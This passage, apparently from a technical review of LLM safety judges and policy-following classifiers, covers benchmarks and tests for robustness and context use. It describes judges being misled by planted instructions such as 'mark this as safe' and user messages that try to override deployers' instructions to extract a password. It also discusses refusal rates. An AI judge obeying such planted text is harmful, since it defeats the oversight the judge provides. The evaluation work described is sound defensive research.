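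On the third principle, between 18 and 43 per cent of the small judges' verdict changes under equivalent rewrites were on clear cases. The figure for GPT-5.6-sol was 31 per cent, and Weng and colleagues rate it "fragile" on that basis alone. But this measure doesn't subtract the changes that occur when the same prompt is rerun. GPT-5.6-sol changed its verdict no more often after a rewrite than on a rerun, so its result is better evidence of random variation than of sensitivity to wording. Taking the majority verdict from several runs would probably reduce this variation.

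A changed verdict can show that a judge is unreliable even when the new verdict is correct. In one of their examples, an agent correctly refuses an illegal request, but the judge labels the refusal "unsafe" until the exceptions are moved to the front of the policy.

### Whether the two studies agree

Alloula and colleagues found judges hard to steer, while Weng and colleagues changed up to 71 per cent of verdicts. Much of the difference probably comes from the cases, since verdicts on borderline cases are the easiest to change. Weng and colleagues deliberately took half of their ASSEBench sample from borderline records, which people label differently under strict and lenient standards, although such records make up only about a tenth of the collection.

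The policy changes also differed. A lenient policy that forbids only "clear and significant" violations keeps the usual definition of harm but raises the threshold for a violation. Alloula and colleagues asked judges to treat self-harm content as safe, or requests for support services as unsafe, which contradicts what the models learned. The two results are consistent if judges can adjust how strict they are but have trouble accepting a different definition of harm.

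Neither result shows that the judges changed the right verdicts by the right amount. The test for the second principle checks only the direction of the changes, so a judge that called everything "safe" under the lenient policy would get a perfect score.

### Documents and user profiles

Two benchmarks from 2025 test whether models use other kinds of context. In *Does Context Matter?*, Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question or a request for a summary, a source text and two responses, and asked which response was better. The judges had to consider, in order, whether refusing to answer was appropriate, whether each response was faithful to the source, how complete it was and how concise it was. The benchmark, ContextualJudgeBench, has 2,000 of these response pairs.

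A judge scores a point only if it picks the better response in both orders of presentation, so guessing gives 25 per cent. OpenAI's o1 did best with 55.3 per cent, ahead of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The exact scores matter less here than the kinds of error, because these are early reasoning models and the task concerns the quality of answers, not safety or privacy.

One kind of comparison tests whether a judge recognises missing information. When the source text contained the answer, o1 preferred the correct response, which gave that answer, 96 per cent of the time. When the source didn't contain the answer, o1 preferred the correct response, which admitted this, only 48 per cent of the time. A privacy judge with the same bias would tend to give a definite verdict where "not stated" or "it depends" would be better.

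Xu and colleagues also checked the explanations of six judges and found that many correct choices were based on the wrong criterion. When a choice counted as correct only if the reason was also right, accuracy fell by about 20 points on average. GPT-4o checked the explanations, so its mistakes affect this figure. Telling the judge which criterion to use helped only a little, which suggests that the main difficulty was comparing the responses with the source rather than remembering the order of the criteria.

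The other benchmark, from *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025), tests whether models consider who is asking. It pairs 157 user profiles with requests that are harmless for most people, such as ordering beer, but risky for someone who is pregnant or has an alcohol disorder. Across 18 models from the GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 generation or earlier, the average refusal rate on risky requests was 18.6 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 63.8 per cent. Three versions of Llama Guard scored between 4 and 6 per cent, so they nearly always missed the risk even though they were given the profile.

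Asking the model to write guidelines for the particular user and then apply them raised the average for the 15 general-purpose models from 21.3 to 28.0 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose to 83.5 per cent, and the model also became slightly more helpful on harmless requests.

For most of these models, the benchmark measures refusal, not judgment. A model may notice the risk and still answer with a warning, which the benchmark counts as a failure. Refusal may also be the wrong standard in some cases. Someone with depression who asks what dose of a sleeping pill is dangerous might be better served by a careful reply that offers help. The Llama Guard results are the most relevant to judges because those models are built to classify content. On *CASE-Bench*, however, general-purpose judges did use the context they received, so not all judges have this problem.

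### Classifiers that take a written policy

An ordinary safety classifier learns a policy only indirectly, from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the policy means collecting new labels and retraining it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, that instead take a policy and a text as separate inputs, reason about how the policy applies, and then return a label. OpenAI developed the approach for an internal tool, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. Others have since released similar models, and *Iris Content Guard* (2026) lists Mistral's small Shieldstral among the current ones.

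In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI gave its own models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. The larger safeguard model scored 46.3 per cent, the smaller 43.6, GPT-5 with reasoning 43.2, and the larger model's predecessor, which lacked the special training, 32.5. The training clearly helped, but OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better on complex risks.

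*SafePyramid*, from researchers at ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, is an independent test. Judges read a conversation and a policy and list every rule the conversation breaks. The easiest policies have about 16 separate rules. The next level adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules. The hardest level rewrites everything in terms of an invented framework, so judges can't rely on what they already know. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the judge's list was exactly right.

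| Judge and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

Requiring an exact match on all 29 rules is a strict standard. A judge that is right about each rule 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would get all 29 right in only 41 per cent of cases. Mistakes in the answer key would lower even a perfect judge's score, to about 56 per cent if 2 per cent of the labels were wrong. Models produced the labels, and experts agreed with over 90 per cent of those they reviewed, so some errors probably remain.

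Even so, the specialized model handles exceptions poorly. A less strict measure is the share of rules listed by either the judge or the answer key on which the two disagree. When the policy included exceptions and conditions, this share was 52 per cent for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and 15 per cent for GPT-5.5.

Asking about one rule at a time raised the specialized model's exact matches on those policies from 2.0 to 42.3 per cent. The model could apply a rule when someone had already gathered the relevant exceptions, but it could not work through the whole policy alone. This limitation matters for privacy law because its clauses often depend on one another. A builder with a long policy should probably split it up, though this requires many more calls to the model.

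More reasoning also helps with complicated policies. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting tested made little difference for separate rules. On a measure that gives credit for nearly complete lists, it added 5.5 points for rules with exceptions and 14.5 points for the invented framework.

### Training on changed policies

If judges apply one idea of harm whatever the policy because their training labels reflect only one, training them on varied policies might help. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) tried this in *AdaGuard* for judges of agents' actions. They changed a permission, threshold or exception in the policy so that the same record of an agent's actions needed a different verdict. They also did the reverse, keeping the policy and changing what the agent did. *SingGuard* (2026) uses altered policies in a similar way for text and images.

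The 4-billion-parameter AdaGuard reached 89.3 per cent accuracy on a test set held out from the same collection. A fixed-policy classifier of the same size, from the model family Feng and colleagues started with, scored 59.0 per cent. On DynaBench, an earlier test of user-written policies, AdaGuard scored 71.8 per cent and DynaGuard-8B, the larger model released with that benchmark, scored 80.1 per cent. DynaGuard-8B scored 64.1 per cent on AdaGuard's test. Each model therefore did better on its own developers' test than on the other. Similarly, a judge trained on one set of laws may gain little on another. A builder should give little weight to a policy-following score from the developer's own benchmark.

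Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested whether DynaGuard-8B relies on the rules. They took conversations that broke a rule and deleted only that rule, which made "safe" the correct verdict. DynaGuard gave the correct new verdict in 36 per cent of cases. Qwen3-4B, a smaller general-purpose model, did so in 64 per cent, and in 82 per cent when it could reason first. The 64 per cent may be too generous, because Qwen3-4B without reasoning had an F1 of only 27 per cent with the full policy, and it is unclear how the test treats violations the model had missed before the rule was deleted. The comparison with reasoning is fairer, because that version's F1 with the full policy was almost the same as DynaGuard's.

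Changing the order of the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy, from 81.7 to 74.2 per cent. Li and colleagues were arguing for their own competing model, but both tests are easy to repeat.

### An adaptable judge is easier to mislead

A judge that readily accepts new information will also accept false information. Suppose Alice's email to Bob's employer includes the line "Bob has signed the authorization", but he hasn't. A judge that is highly sensitive to context may approve the disclosure because of that line. A judge that rarely changes its answer in response to context might correctly prohibit the disclosure, but only by luck. Irrelevant legal rules returned by a search can mislead a judge in the same way.

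Alloula and colleagues warn of this danger but didn't test it, since their misleading explanations were irrelevant, not false. OpenAI's report offers some indirect evidence from six tests in which a user's message tried to override the instructions of whoever had set up the model, for example by coaxing it into revealing a password. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard did worse than its predecessor in all six. The larger version did worse in four and better in two. These tests used the models as chatbots, which OpenAI advises against, so they show only that training a model to follow policies doesn't automatically teach it whose instructions to follow.

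Much of the conflict disappears if the organization running the judge can change the policy freely, but the judge treats statements in the case as unverified claims. AdaGuard's prompt separates the two by putting the policy in the system instructions and the agent's record in a section marked as untrusted. This helps against a planted instruction such as "mark this as safe", but the system still has to look up the form to establish whether Bob really signed it.

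### Checks to run before use

A builder can test all of this with a few hundred calls to the judge. The first step is to run the same prompts several times unchanged and measure how often the verdicts differ, because differences found in the other tests mean little unless they are more frequent than this.

One way to test whether a judge follows its policy is to compare its accuracy on labelled cases with and without the policy. If accuracy stays the same, the judge may be ignoring the policy, or the policy may match what the judge already learned. Only cases where the policy's requirements are unusual can distinguish these two explanations. Accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points when Li and colleagues removed policies written for particular applications, compared with about two points for the conventional policy that Alloula and colleagues used.

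**Reversing one rule** that decides many of the test cases can test whether the judge follows the policy it is given. For Alice and Bob, a clinic could add a house rule that only the records office may give patients their reports. The judge should then label Alice giving Bob his own report "prohibited" under the clinic's policy. If it still permits this, it is probably applying HIPAA from memory. Smaller edits are worth trying too. In an example from *Jev-Guard* (2026), a policy cut the time a company could keep data from 90 days to 30. The judge's safety label for a 90-day request correctly changed to "unsafe", but its separate compliance label stayed "compliant".

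A case should count as correct only if the judge gets it right under both versions of the rule, the approach *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) takes for images. A judge that always gives the same answer then scores zero. The test should also include cases the rule change doesn't affect, to catch verdicts that change for no reason. About 50 affected cases give a rough estimate. If the judge gets 40 right, the 95 per cent interval runs from 67 to 89 per cent.

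**Irrelevant context.** Testers can give each case the explanation, retrieved clause or past decision that belongs to another case. Verdicts that were correct without any context shouldn't change more often than they do on reruns. Testers can also add details that have no bearing on the rules. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers and review notes to a policy, judges changed between 2.5 and 10.5 per cent of their verdicts, mostly from "safe" to "unsafe". A few cases should also contain a false claim that the judge could detect, such as a consent form dated after the disclosure.

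These checks should use the policy that the judge will apply. Of the four small judges that Weng and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected by rewording under their main policy but the most affected under a second one.
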